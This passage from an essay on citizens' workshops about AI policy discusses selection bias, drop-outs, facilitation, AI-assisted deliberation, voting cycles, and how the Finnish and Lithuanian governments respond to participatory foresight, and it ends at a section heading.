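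Bruns (2026), in *Drivers of Citizens' Willingness to Engage in AI Governance*, summarises a conference talk by Hal Xu about surveys of some 500 people each in the United States, Spain and Australia. People with more experience of AI, and people more confident in their knowledge of it, tended to view AI more favourably and to be more willing to engage in its governance. People who actually knew more tended to be less favourable and less willing. The patterns differed somewhat between countries, and saying that one is willing is much easier than spending a day at a workshop. But if the result holds for attendance, a workshop on AI would probably attract too many people who are experienced with AI and confident in their knowledge of it, and too few who know a lot about it.

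Using AI to help run a workshop can also put people off. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI than one that humans ran. Willingness was higher among people who saw benefits in AI and lower among those who saw risks. The study looked at AI as a tool for deliberation, not as the topic, but a ministry that announces an AI note-taker in its invitation may lose some of the worried participants it needs.

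The most direct remedy is a quota for attitudes to AI. In the invented case, 36 seats would go to 7 enthusiasts, 18 indifferent people and 11 worried people, and support for the proposal would fall from 54% to about 46%, as it should. But the indifferent people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. If 60% of them favoured the proposal instead of 50%, support would rise to about 51%. The ministry also needs to know how common each attitude is, and it will normally get that figure from a survey that some people also refuse to answer.

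Analysts can also estimate each volunteer's *p* from known traits and give those who were less likely to volunteer better odds in the draw. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) applies this method to Climate Assembly UK and estimates an average *p* of 2.9% and a minimum of 0.78%. The method can make residents' overall chances of a seat nearly equal, but only if the estimates are right. It cannot correct for unrecorded reasons for refusing, and no method can correct for a group in which everyone refuses.

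Organisers should therefore measure the gap as well as try to close it. In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) surveyed members of the Austrian assembly, volunteers who were not selected, and a sample of the population. Comparing volunteers with the population shows the effect of self-selection, and comparing members with unselected volunteers shows the effect of attending. A ministry could do the same with five questions about AI, copied from a recent national survey to avoid paying for a new one.

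### Drop-outs

Matschoss, Repo and Timonen report in *National Report on Finland* that 48 people had confirmed for the Finnish CIMULACT day in January 2016. Several cancelled in the last few days, the organisers recruited replacements, and 42 people came, 30 women and 12 men. A random draw from equal numbers of women and men would produce a split this uneven, in either direction, less than 1% of the time. The published breakdown covers only the people who came, so readers cannot tell whether men were harder to recruit or more likely to cancel.

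The participants were reasonably mixed in age and education, but 26 of the 42 lived in the city of Helsinki, which is home to about one in nine Finns. The organisers also listed "motivated to participate" as a criterion of national relevance. Choosing motivated people selects for a high *p*, which makes self-selection worse.

Drop-out grows when participants have to meet more than once. CIVISTI's Finnish panel had 23 members in May 2009. When the organisers invited them back in October 2010 to judge what experts had made of their visions, 16 came (Saastamoinen and Rask, 2010, *Second CIVISTI Citizen Consultation, Finland*). Twelve of the 16, or 75%, called a proposal for research on biorefineries highly desirable. If all seven absent members had disagreed, the figure for the whole panel would have been 52%, and if all seven had agreed, 83%. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting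 the 75% alone, and any team can calculate it in a minute.

In one series that Andersen and colleagues reviewed, 57 people attended the first workshop, 9 the second and 20 the third, so at least 11 of the 20 had missed the second. If the third group wanted something different from the second, nobody could tell whether people had changed their minds or different people had turned up.

Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) examined 22 Canadian and 3 American assemblies in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*. They found that young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out more often than others. Likely causes include illness, transport problems, childcare that falls through and last-minute changes to work shifts, which people with little money find harder to overcome.

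Many organisers keep reserves, but often choose them in the same proportions as the panel. Suppose 6 of 36 members are under 25 and each has a 30% chance of dropping out, compared with 10% for everyone else. The organisers should expect to lose 1.8 young members and 3 others. Five reserves in the panel's proportions would include about one young person, but two or three would be better.

Assos and colleagues automate this reasoning. Their program uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulates many possible sets of absences and picks the reserves who would best restore the quotas on average. On real data it restored the quotas better than common practice and needed fewer reserves. It assumes that members drop out independently, so it would fail if a rail strike kept everyone from one region at home. The organisers of a workshop of 36 can do much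 the same by hand if someone has kept records from earlier events. Paying travel costs in advance and ringing people the week before are also sensible precautions.

### Groups too small for the room

Chance alone would make a workshop unreliable even if everyone invited accepted and nobody dropped out. The table assumes a perfect random draw of 36 people.

| Group's share of the population | Chance that nobody from it attends | Chance that one person or nobody attends | People needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
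|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 11% | 29 |
| 5% | 16% | 46% | 59 |
| 2% | 48% | 84% | 149 |

The second column is (1 − share)³⁶. One member of a group is better than none, but one wheelchair user cannot represent all disabled people, and the other participants may treat her as if she could.

Quotas on single traits do not guarantee combinations of traits. A workshop can have the right number of women and of migrants but no migrant women. Spada and Peixoto imagine a population with five groups each for age, income, education and place, and two for gender. A panel with one person from each combination would need 5⁴ × 2, or 1,250, members. The median panel in the OECD's collection has 40.

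Votes are just as imprecise. For a random group of 36, the 95% margin of error on an evenly split question is about 16 points, and that applies only to the opinions people arrive with. After a day's discussion, people at the same table have influenced one another, so their opinions are no longer independent. If a tenth of the variation in final opinions lies between tables of six, the 36 participants are equivalent to 36 / (1 + 5 × 0.1) = 24 independent ones, and the margin grows to 20 points. Spada and Peixoto conclude that estimating what a whole population would decide after deliberation would take several identical events, which hardly any ministry will pay for.

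Many handbooks recommend that an assembly adopt only proposals with about 80% support, so that even if the assembly overstates public support by 30 points, a majority of the population would still be in favour. This is a useful safeguard against claiming too much, but it favours the status quo, because a proposal with 70% support in the room would fail even though most of the public may well want it.

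Organisers can reserve seats for a small group, as with the 12 benefit claimants, or give it a meeting of its own. EU-CIEMBLY is testing separate meetings with people across Europe who face insecure housing. If neither is possible, a few interviews before the workshop will at least reveal the group's objections.

### People who may not take part

Organisers commonly set a minimum age, require an address in the country and hold the workshop in the national language. Each rule is convenient and some are hard to avoid, but together they exclude many of the people whom advanced AI will affect longest.

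Suppose a team meets in December 2026 to discuss life with AI in 2050. Everyone now under 18 will then be between about 24 and 41, working or looking for work in whatever economy results. No one who will be under 24 in 2050 has been born yet. A participant who is 60 now will be 84. She may care a great deal about her grandchildren's prospects, but she can give only her own opinion, not theirs.

Age limits are the easiest to change. The Swiss organisers accepted people from 16. A ministry could hold sessions in schools for younger children, with parental consent and simpler scenarios. It should keep their results separate, because a class of 13-year-olds with a teacher in the room is a different kind of group from a panel of adults.

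Citizens who live abroad can meet online, and the Lithuanian team held a discussion with some of them. Foreigners outside the country are harder to include. If a European government buys an AI system that workers in Kenya helped to train, those workers have a stake in the contract but aren't listed on any European address register. The organisers of a global citizens' assembly used satellite imagery to distribute invitations at random across the world, but a national team will rarely have the money to do this. It can interview a few of the workers instead, but it should not describe its result as the view of everyone affected.

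Nobody can sample future generations. A team can ask one participant to argue on their behalf, and that person may well raise objections that others had missed. But the minutes should record these as the participant's arguments, not as the preferences of people born in 2040. Collingridge's advice to prefer technologies that governments can still correct probably helps future generations more, because it leaves them able to change what they disagree with.

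### The defenders' reply

Organisers who accept all this can answer that a workshop is meant to collect reasons and a range of views, not to measure percentages. For many purposes they are right. A caseworker who explains why a refused claimant needs someone to phone has improved the policy, whether 2% of the population shares her view or 60%. If the ministry writes "participants raised the following objections", the skew among volunteers does not make the list false.

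Self-selection may also make the list of views incomplete. Suppose that 10% of adults have a certain worry about AI, such as a fear that an automated agency would share their data with the police. A random group of 36 adults would include nobody with this worry only 2% of the time. If people with the worry are a quarter as willing to attend as everyone else, which is plausible for people who avoid official letters, they make up 2.7% of the volunteers. A workshop of 36 volunteers then has a 37% chance of including none of them, and readers of the finished list could not tell what was missing.

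The reply fails altogether once organisers count preferences, as they do when a scenario workshop ranks its proposals. "The participants' first priority" and "most people at the workshop" are both claims about numbers. Ministries like such phrases because they are short, and by the time a minister uses them in a speech, the workshop's participants have usually become "citizens".

Who takes part also affects whether other people accept the group's conclusions. In a survey experiment with 1,308 people, *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* found that involving a randomly selected panel could make a decision seem considerably more legitimate. Even minor biases in the panel's composition substantially reduced this gain, and larger ones could eliminate it. A ministry that wants a workshop to add legitimacy as well as ideas therefore cannot dismiss questions about selection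 as a misunderstanding of the method.

Defenders argue more persuasively that a skewed workshop may still resemble the public more closely than the lobbyists and officials who would otherwise advise the ministry. That is a good reason to hold the workshop, but it does not justify calling the result "what the public wants". Spada and Peixoto suggest that organisers stop claiming to represent everyone and name the gap they are trying to fill. A workshop achieves something definite if it brings people whose claims were refused into a decision previously left to software suppliers and civil servants, and organisers can show this without estimating a margin of error.

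### What organisers must publish

Good disclosure is possible at little cost. The Swiss report on AI separates respondents, volunteers and members, and the University of Zurich openly states that a national citizens' assembly had slightly too many members from Central Switzerland and Ticino. To let outsiders judge a selection, organisers should publish:

- the population in one sentence, the list they used, and whom the list and the eligibility rules left out;
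- the number of people invited, answering, volunteering, selected, confirmed and present at each session;
- the text of the invitation, the payment and practical help on offer, and how many participants already knew the organisers;
- each quota, the source of its target figure, and how they filled the seats;
- a comparison of the population, the volunteers and the people present, covering education, political interest and several opinions about AI from before the discussion;
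- the groups they looked for and failed to find, with any reasons that people gave for refusing or dropping out.

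## Running the discussion and reading preferences out of it

A ministry that chooses its participants well can still get a misleading result. Facilitators may steer the discussion, and the report's writer may read more into the visions than the participants meant.

### Facilitators who know the subject

According to Andersen and colleagues, organisers who are also experts on the subject can shape the result when they frame the opening task, guide the discussion and revise the final text. Suppose a woman at a table on AI in hospitals says that a doctor should check every scan. If her facilitator tests diagnostic software for a living, he may reply that the doctors in his trials introduced as many errors as they removed. She may have wanted a doctor there to explain the result to her, but she will probably drop the point before anyone finds out.

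People tend to defer to experts most when time is short and the subject is technical, as in a one-day workshop on AI. It helps to separate facilitating from providing expertise. Facilitators should have no stake in AI, and experts should join a group only when participants have a factual question, answer it and leave. A facilitator who knows little about AI may not notice that a group has based its vision on a misunderstanding, but an expert can correct that later in the day.

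Facilitators also influence when a workshop moves from one phase to the next. *Social Foundation of Scenario Planning* (2017), an article on a planning process at a Danish non-governmental organisation, explains such transitions as social negotiation. In practice, the participants at a table stop criticising scenarios when most of them look ready to move on, and anyone who still has an objection must delay the others to voice it. Before each transition, the facilitator can ask whether anyone has an objection that is not yet written down.

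Some participants will stay quiet even then. Researchers who ran a scenario process on forestry around Slovakia's Slovenský raj National Park deliberately included the Roma minority. According to Andersen and colleagues, about 95% of the minority participants had only primary schooling, and bad experiences at earlier public meetings kept them from participating fully. One of their representatives said that "they won't take our comments seriously anyway". Selection had succeeded here, because it included people whom local decisions usually overlook, but the discussion still favoured everyone else. The researchers concluded that the process had benefited both the minority and the majority, although they were assessing workshops they had conducted themselves.

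A team that expects a similar gap could interview people beforehand and, with their permission, share their points with the workshop in writing. It could also let them meet among themselves first, as the Danish organisers did with each of their four roles. In a workshop on AI, a warehouse worker seated beside people who talk about "agents" and "models" may well decide that she has nothing to add, although she may be the only person at the table whose work is assigned by a scheduling algorithm.

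### One vision per table

On the CIMULACT visioning day, each table had to hand in a single vision by late afternoon. About 95% of the participants who filled in the closing questionnaire agreed that they had reached consensus despite their different opinions, but the task left them little choice. Their answers do not distinguish people who were persuaded from people who gave way.

Merging ideas into a shared vision can hide objections. Suppose that at each of six tables, five people want AI tutors in schools and one wants no AI in schools at all. Each group merges its ideas and writes that AI should "support teachers responsibly". Only the word "responsibly" reflects the objection. A reader of the six visions would conclude that nobody opposed AI in schools, although six of the 36 participants (17%) did.

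The seating plan contributed to this. Organisers usually spread different kinds of people across the tables, which improves the conversation but leaves a small minority outnumbered at every table. If the six objectors had sat together, one of the six visions would have been theirs. A team can get some of the benefits of both arrangements by mixing the tables and also publishing the short stories that participants write alone before merging them.

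Dot voting removes more of the participants' preferences. If 28 people put their dots on a table's first draft and 8 on its second, the table will normally drop the second, a future that 22% of voters preferred. The team can keep a record of that preference by printing the votes beside every draft, including the losing ones. ETIP Bioenergy's *D 5.2 Citizens visions* (2025), the catalogue of the bioenergy workshops in four countries, shows only the highest-ranked visions. Dots also let late voters see which draft is winning, which paper slips in an envelope would prevent.

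Participants agree even more easily when the scenario is set far in the future. The researchers who designed the CIMULACT day warn of a "veil of ignorance" effect that others had described in scenario building. The name comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. Participants likewise do not know who will gain or lose, and they smooth over conflicts so that the outcome looks fair to everyone. A hospital manager and a nurses' representative can easily agree that in 2050 AI will "relieve staff of routine work", but if the year were 2028, they would have to say how many posts the hospital would cut.

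Some of this is useful, because people who are not defending their own jobs may think more fairly. But a ministry needs to know about the conflict, which it will have to deal with long before 2050. After each table has finished its vision, the facilitator can bring out more of the conflict by asking what would have to happen in the next two years and who would be worse off.

### Three groups in Berlin with three assigned tones

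SCRIPTS, a Berlin research cluster studying challenges to liberal societies, held a workshop in May 2026 on how AI might change such societies by 2036. The invitation, SCRIPTS's *Contested Futures* (2026), offered 10 to 15 places to people who registered by email and was aimed partly at science fiction fans. Seventeen people came, according to SCRIPTS's *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?* (2026). They included a retired computer specialist, a doctoral student and the head of AI at a Bavarian firm. The organisers asked one group to write a dystopia, another a utopia and a third an ambivalent future, and each group had a science fiction expert as a coach.

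Each group produced the type of future the organisers had assigned to it. The dystopia began in a robot doctor's waiting room and ended with Berliners watching the Olympic Games on giant screens because the city had failed to become the host. In the ambivalent future, some children learned with a public AI system while richer parents paid for a better one. In the utopia, AI helped pupils to learn, left teachers more time for ethics and debate, and reduced bureaucracy so much that the city built a skate park in record time. The three coaches then wrote their own texts, which SCRIPTS (2026) published in June under the same three labels.

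The results are evenly divided between hope, fear and mixed feelings because the organisers fixed that division in advance, so the split doesn't show what participants thought. The format may also have changed how people felt. Hermann (2026), in *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias*, recalls a man in the utopian group, which she coached, who had spent an hour imagining a good future, as the organisers had asked. He was deeply moved and said he had never thought so positively about the future. In the dystopian group he might have felt differently, and a questionnaire given at the end would have recorded either feeling as his view of AI.

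The details of each scenario are more informative than its tone. In its scenario, the utopian group broke up monopolies, socialised technology companies' profits and introduced a basic income before it could imagine AI doing any good. A ministry could ask other people whether they share these conditions for accepting AI. The utopian and ambivalent groups both turned to schools, but each had only about five people, so this could easily be a coincidence.

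SCRIPTS aimed to produce new perspectives and literary texts, not to measure opinion, so assigning the tones made sense. Hermann had seen earlier workshops produce positive visions full of flying cars and household robots, and a group without a coach might have done the same. Assigning a tone becomes a problem when the team forgets that it did so. CIMULACT required every future to be desirable, which amounted to assigning the utopia to every table. To learn about preferences, a team could have each group write both a hopeful and a gloomy future, with half the groups starting with the hopeful one and half with the gloomy one, and look for concerns that appear in both.

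### AI systems in the room

The EU Policy Lab, part of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, has tried using AI to represent future citizens. Its *Many futures, many voices* (2026) describes a session in which participants opened four backpacks that young Europeans had supposedly left behind in 2040. They tried to work out who the owners were from the objects inside, such as a "sensory limitation visor" and a cross-species communicator. Then they could talk to the owners, four AI characters named Zane, Rowan, Nova and Cypher, and consider which policies might help them.

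The silent objects led to the richest conversations. The characters were engaging and sometimes irritating, but their answers could feel too specific, which left participants less to imagine together. Some exchanges began to feel like an interrogation. Participants also remarked that it is hard to make policy for people whose values nobody knows. These are the organisers' impressions of a single session. The team had based the characters on a scan for early signs of change, but whatever Nova wants in 2040 still comes from a language model and the people who instructed it. Her answers can start a discussion, but they don't belong in any account of what young people want.

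AI can also run the discussion or draft its result. In the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, one language model drafts statements for a group and another predicts which of them the members will endorse. Members criticise the draft, and the system revises it. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that participants in a large British study rated the system's statements above those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the AI's statements at just over 56%, a modest margin. The system took up dissenting views as well as the majority's. But the same article cites Volpe's objection that software built to maximise consensus may work against deliberation, because people who deliberate need not be seeking consensus.

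Participants may all endorse a statement without it being what any of them wants. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains the "common ground" that the Habermas Machine looks for as propositions people accept for the purposes of a conversation but may not deeply believe. The paper treats the system's statements as proposals that participants may change or reject. Used that way, the system could save a table an hour of drafting. If the ministry wants to see disagreement, a tool such as Pol.is is a better fit, because it groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements instead of producing a single text.

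Two large experiments tested AI as a live facilitator in text chats. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event. Each member knew only some of the facts, and the best city looked second-best or worse to everyone until the group pooled what it knew. Each group had an AI facilitator, an untrained human facilitator, a single written reminder to share information, or no help.

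| | No facilitator | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 30% | 23% |

The AI got more facts out of the groups, probably because it called on people by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. The differences in the second row are small enough to be chance, so the extra facts did not clearly lead to better decisions. A human facilitator can also draw out facts by asking each person in turn.

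Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had groups of three discuss for five minutes how to divide real money among charities. In the larger of their two studies, with 675 people, each group talked once without a facilitator and once with each of two AI facilitators. The AI did not significantly increase agreement, though most groups already agreed so closely that there was little room for improvement. But it did change where the money went. With one of the facilitators, a women's charity received 5.5 percentage points less than in discussions without AI. The chat records suggest this happened because the AI's summaries often repeated an unusual split that one person had proposed, which then became the focus of discussion.

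Participants nevertheless preferred having the AI, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but counts of how often each person wrote showed no such improvement. Participants' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a discussion was fair, with or without AI. Parisi and colleagues had no human facilitators for comparison, and a person who sums up can also turn one participant's number into everyone's starting point. Both experiments used models that are now old, and strangers typing for a few minutes is very different from people talking around a table all day.

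On this evidence, a ministry could let an AI system take notes and draft summaries, as long as participants correct them before anyone else reads them. But a company's model would be a poor choice to lead a discussion about how far governments should restrict that company.

### What a set of visions lacks

Suppose the day has gone well and six tables have each written a vision of AI in the care of old people, four of which keep a human carer in charge. The ministry is tempted to report that two thirds of the tables want human carers.

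Participants at the other two tables may not disagree. They wrote about loneliness and housing and never considered who should be in charge, because nobody had given all six tables the same alternatives. None of the four visions mentions what the carers would cost or how long people would wait for one, so the ministry cannot tell whether participants would still want human carers if they knew both. One vision is mainly about the human carer, while another mentions her only in half a sentence added at the end. A majority of tables may also not be a majority of participants. If four of the six participants at each of those four tables wanted a human carer, and nobody at the other two tables did, the total is 16 out of 36, which is a minority.

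A vision can still be very informative about what people value and which problems they notice.

### What experts keep and what they drop

Citizens' visions seldom reach a minister in their original words. Repo and Matschoss (2019), in *Considering expert takeovers in citizen involvement processes*, could measure what happens to visions along the way because the EU project CASI recorded citizens' and experts' choices separately. In 2015, 230 citizens in 12 countries wrote 50 visions of a sustainable future. Over two days in Copenhagen, 22 experts picked 27 of them, turned each into a priority for European research and ranked the priorities.

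Repo and Matschoss sorted the visions into seven topics using a program that finds words that tend to occur together. A vision's secondary topic counts half as much as its main one.

| Topic | Visions | Share that experts took forward |
|---|---|---|
| Energy production and renewables | 6.5 | 85% |
| Quality of food products | 10 | 75% |
| Public transport in a green city | 5.5 | 73% |
| Urban farming | 2 | 50% |
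| Education for sustainability | 8 | 38% |
| Society and change in human life | 21.5 | 37% |
| Personalised working time | 6 | 33% |

Together, the first three topics had a 77% success rate and the last three 37%. The experts favoured technical systems over social and personal life, which the citizens had written about most. They did so because their task was to propose research, and it is easier to find a research question in a vision of a decentralised power grid than in one of people respecting each other. The 27 priorities are therefore a misleading guide to what was on the citizens' minds.

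A group of mostly the same citizens later ranked the 27 priorities themselves. Their combined ranking correlated with the experts' at only 0.145, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The experts ranked better electricity transmission first, while the citizens ranked it twelfth. The citizens' first choice was local and regional farming, which the experts had ranked nineteenth. Repo and Matschoss conclude that citizens generally prefer social and personal futures. The visions support this conclusion better than the ranking does, since the citizens' top five also included renewable energy, construction and traffic infrastructure.

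The vision "New sustainable energy economy" shows how the wording changed. It called for the whole world to give up nuclear power and predicted that the big monopolistic suppliers would disappear. The experts turned it into a priority for research on business models and changing institutions, with topics from grid security to "energy democracy" but no mention of nuclear power or monopolies. They ranked this priority second, and the citizens ranked it eighteenth. The citizens still judged it a good match for the vision, and on average they rated all the priorities between moderately and largely faithful. The experts had kept the subject and dropped the demand, which is harder to notice than falsification. With AI, "nobody should learn from a machine that they are dying" could become "research on empathetic interfaces" in the same way.

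CIMULACT's partners found a similar difference when they compared their citizen-based research topics with experts' foresight reports. According to CORDIS's *Citizen involvement makes a unique contribution to more socially grounded research priorities*, the subjects largely overlapped, but experts concentrated on economic and technical aspects, and citizens on how each development would affect people. The comparison's main author thought neither approach was superior.

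A team can limit the damage by printing each recommendation beside the vision it came from and asking the people who wrote the vision what is missing. The bioenergy project took a step in this direction by having citizens rate the experts' proposals from 1 to 5 on how relatable and feasible each was and how much each would affect their own lives, according to ETIP Bioenergy's *Recommendations for integrating citizen visions into bioenergy policy*. Those are reasonable questions, but a citizen could give a proposal a 5 on all three and still not want it.

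### When majorities run in a circle

Letting participants vote on the same options solves several of these problems, but the vote can fail in a way that organisers rarely check for. In an invented example, 36 people at three tables of 12 compare three futures for disability benefit.

| Future | Waiting time | Wrong refusals | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice: AI advises, and an official decides | 1 month | 4 in 100 | €40 million |
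| Automation: AI decides, and an official can overrule it | 1 day | 5 in 100 | €15 million |
| Officials: no AI, but more staff | 6 weeks | 4 in 100 | €70 million |

After a long discussion, everyone at a table agrees on a ranking:

- Table 1 prefers Advice, then Automation, then Officials. It wants a person to decide, but finds six weeks and €70 million too much.
- Table 2 prefers Automation, then Officials, then Advice. It wants speed, and thinks that under Advice, officials would sign whatever the AI recommended and nobody would be responsible.
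- Table 3 prefers Officials, then Advice, then Automation. It wants as little AI as possible.

Participants at Tables 1 and 3 prefer Advice to Automation, so Advice wins that vote by 24 to 12. Those at Tables 1 and 2 prefer Automation to Officials, and those at Tables 2 and 3 prefer Officials to Advice, both by the same margin. Each future therefore loses to one of the others, a kind of cycle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

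If the facilitator holds two votes, with the winner of the first going on to meet the remaining future, the order decides everything:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | "The group's choice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice against Automation | Advice | Advice against Officials | Officials |
| Automation against Officials | Automation | Automation against Advice | Advice |
| Officials against Advice | Officials | Officials against Automation | Automation |

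The future that enters the vote last always wins, so a facilitator who knows the participants' rankings can pick the winner by setting the order. A facilitator who doesn't know them still determines the winner by accident when she sets the order. Either way, the report will show that a two-thirds majority backed the winner. Asking only for first choices does not help, because the futures tie at 12 votes each.

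Circles are not very common. If all six possible rankings were equally likely, about 9% of large groups voting on three options would produce one. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that circles cannot arise among an odd number of voters if the options form a line and everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Here the line would run from no AI through advice to automation, and Table 2 breaks the pattern by preferring both ends to the middle. If it had put Advice second, Advice would have beaten both other futures by 24 to 12. Table 2's opinion is still sensible, and people may well hold similar opinions about AI, because a human who only appears to be in control can seem worse than having no human in control.

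The remedy is to collect full rankings and compare every pair of options. Three options need three comparisons, which one person can do during the coffee break. If the results form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the team should report it with the reasons each table gave and name no winner.

### A procedure that repairs part of this

A team with two days and a modest survey budget can produce considerably better evidence of participants' preferences than a set of visions. Five steps would fix many of the problems, though they cannot make up for poor selection of participants.

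1. **Hold a private ballot on arrival.** Before the welcome speech, participants answer a few questions about AI, some of them copied from a recent national survey, and rank the three futures. This shows what they thought before anyone influenced them and how far they differ from the public. Each ballot carries a number instead of a name, so that the team can match it with a later one.

2. **Have everyone rate the same scenarios on named trade-offs.** Once they have written their own visions, the participants discuss the three futures with the waiting times, errors and costs in front of them. Each person notes how many extra weeks they would wait for an official to decide, and from 0 to 10 how much they would mind getting their last choice. This supplies the common alternatives, the costs and a rough measure of intensity. The 0 to 10 scale is crude, because one person's 8 may be another's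 5, but it will separate people who would shrug from people who would appeal to a court.

3. **Repeat the private ballot at the end.** The difference between the two ballots shows what the day changed, and the difference between the second ballot and the tables' visions shows how much people conceded in public. The team should publish the individual changes as well as the totals. If 18 people put Advice first in the morning and 18 in the evening, perhaps nobody moved, or perhaps seven left and seven others joined.

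4. **Invite minority statements.** Anyone may add up to 100 words beneath their table's vision, without a name, and nobody may edit them. In the schools example, this could have preserved all six objections. Some people will not write because they expect no one to read it, as in Slovakia, so facilitators should offer to take a statement down in private.

5. **Survey a random sample of the population on the options that the workshop produced.** About 1,000 people see the same three futures and the same figures, in random order, together with any serious alternative from the minority statements. Only this step can supply a count for the population. The workshop makes the survey better in return, since without Table 2 the ministry might never have thought to ask whether people trust officials to disagree with the AI.

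The two ballots take only about ten minutes each, but their results will be rough. Armanto (2024), in *Futures participation as anticipatory practice*, used questionnaires before and after two Finnish workshops for farmers and others in agriculture to see whether the day had changed how they thought about the future. She found no statistically significant change among the 26 of 47 attendees who responded. With so few respondents, the questionnaires would probably have missed a change smaller than about half a standard deviation. Her interviews, however, showed that farmers carried the experience into their daily lives, so a team should ask people for reasons as well as numbers.

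The survey also has limits, because most respondents will spend a minute on a question that the participants discussed for two days, and some of the people invited to take it will refuse. The survey and the workshop may disagree, and the ballots help to explain why. Suppose that half the survey's respondents put Automation first. At the workshop, 16 of the 36 participants (44%) did so on arrival, but only 9 did at the end. The difference between the survey and the arrival ballot is small enough to be chance. The drop from 16 to 9 happened during the workshop, and the minority statements and notes may explain it, for example if they show that people began to ask who would answer for a wrong refusal. If the survey shows that Automation is the most popular first choice, the ministry can report that, along with the fact that some supporters abandoned it after discussion and their reasons. The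 ministry should also check whether those who abandoned it all sat with the same facilitator.

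## Getting an answer from those who decide

A ministry can ignore the results of even a well-run workshop, and CIMULACT's participants were unsure whether theirs would inspire anything. Before a workshop starts, organisers can settle who has to respond to the results, how and by when, though they cannot make a government agree with them.

### Five links between a workshop and a decision

A published report is the weakest link between participants and decision-makers, because nobody has to read it. In Finland, 40 dialogues about the country's future contributed to a public summary on security and trust in autumn 2024, according to Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026), a report by parliament's Committee for the Future. The summary may have influenced somebody, but publication alone doesn't tell participants whether it did.

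It helps if a particular official or office has to receive the results. *Lietuva 2050* (Trainauskienė, Cibaitė and colleagues, 2022) explains that Lithuanian planners must submit their scenarios to the Government, and that the Office of the Government drafts the national strategy only after ministers have assessed them. Ministers therefore see the scenarios before there is a draft to defend, but they can still ignore them.

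A recipient who has to reply in writing also has to give reasons. When the Lithuanian government circulated its draft vision for 2050, officials assessed every comment in a public table, including those they rejected. The parliament, the Seimas, later did the same. One member of the public complained about odd passages in the easy-to-read version and about missing German and Ukrainian translations. The Seimas rejected the comment because it was about translations and an adapted version, not the official text. The answer is rather bureaucratic, but the person who complained can at least see it and argue with it.

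In a parliamentary debate, politicians have to take a position in public. Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026), a Finnish parliamentary record, shows the Committee for the Future's proposals, including a larger role for civil society in foresight, being put to the whole house.

The strongest link between participants' recommendations and official decisions is a referendum or a statute. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members and a chair, recommended in 2017 that the country replace its constitutional restriction on abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendation, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters approved the change. Parliament then passed a new abortion law. The assembly's recommendation started this process but was not binding, since either parliament or the voters could have stopped it.

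### Finland's report and Parliament's answer

Each electoral term, the Finnish government gives Parliament a Report on the Future in two parts. The first describes how Finland's circumstances might change, and the second covers a theme the government considers especially important. The latest version of the first part appeared on 18 September 2025. Officials from every ministry identified 26 drivers of change and 14 critical uncertainties, wrote four possible developments for each uncertainty, and combined these into four scenarios for 2045. The scenarios are a world of tech giants, a world of cooperation, a world of rival blocs and a world that is falling apart.

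Citizens took part through the 40 dialogues, which the Finnish foundation Erätauko organised with various partners. About 300 people, seven or eight per dialogue, talked about their hopes and worries. The organisers particularly wanted young people to attend. Valtioneuvosto, the Finnish government, gives the dialogues a four-page chapter in its 163-page report, after about 50 pages of scenarios.

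*Towards National Systems Level Foresight* (Kurki, 2021) examines citizens' part in three earlier reports by analysing the documents and consulting key experts from the national foresight system. It considers what participation means both for the reports and for foresight skills across the whole system. The distinction is sensible because people can learn to think about the future even if nobody acts on what they say. But documents and experts can show only how officials planned and described participation, so finding out whether participants felt that anyone had listened would require asking them.

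Parliament took the 2025 report seriously. Seven other committees sent the Committee for the Future their opinions, and it heard almost 60 experts in two rounds. The first dealt with the quality of the report, and the second with seven themes, one of which was the threats and opportunities of AI. The experts praised the work as systematic but made several criticisms that would apply to many national scenarios:

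- The report gives no probabilities, which makes it hard to set priorities.
- It describes the future through states and large structures instead of people's daily lives, and does not examine who would gain or lose in each scenario.
- Because officials wrote it, it concentrates on preparing for risks and has little about futures that Finland might actively pursue.
- By describing some futures, it also limits what politicians will discuss.

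*Eduskunnan kirjelmä EK 25/2026 vp* (Eduskunta, 2026) sets out the eight demands in a resolution that Parliament adopted on 27 May 2026. The government must swap the two parts, so that the broad scenarios are ready about a year before an election and the thematic report comes at the start of a term, when there is still time to act on it. It must use dialogues to examine the report's questions from the standpoint of everyday life, prepare better for the changes AI will bring, and promote the participation of children and young people. Parliament also wants the government to advance a law on responsibility between generations.

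There is good evidence that such demands have some effect. The ministries wrote the 2025 scenarios together because Parliament had asked for this in its resolution on the previous report. The Finnish procedure is therefore a working exchange between government and Parliament, but less obviously one with citizens. The committee heard experts from government, research and organisations, and it lists nobody as a participant in the dialogues. None of the eight demands mentions anything specific that the 300 people wanted. Parliament could easily improve the exchange with citizens by inviting a few of these people to the committee's hearings and replying to the dialogues separately.

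### Who shaped Lithuania 2050

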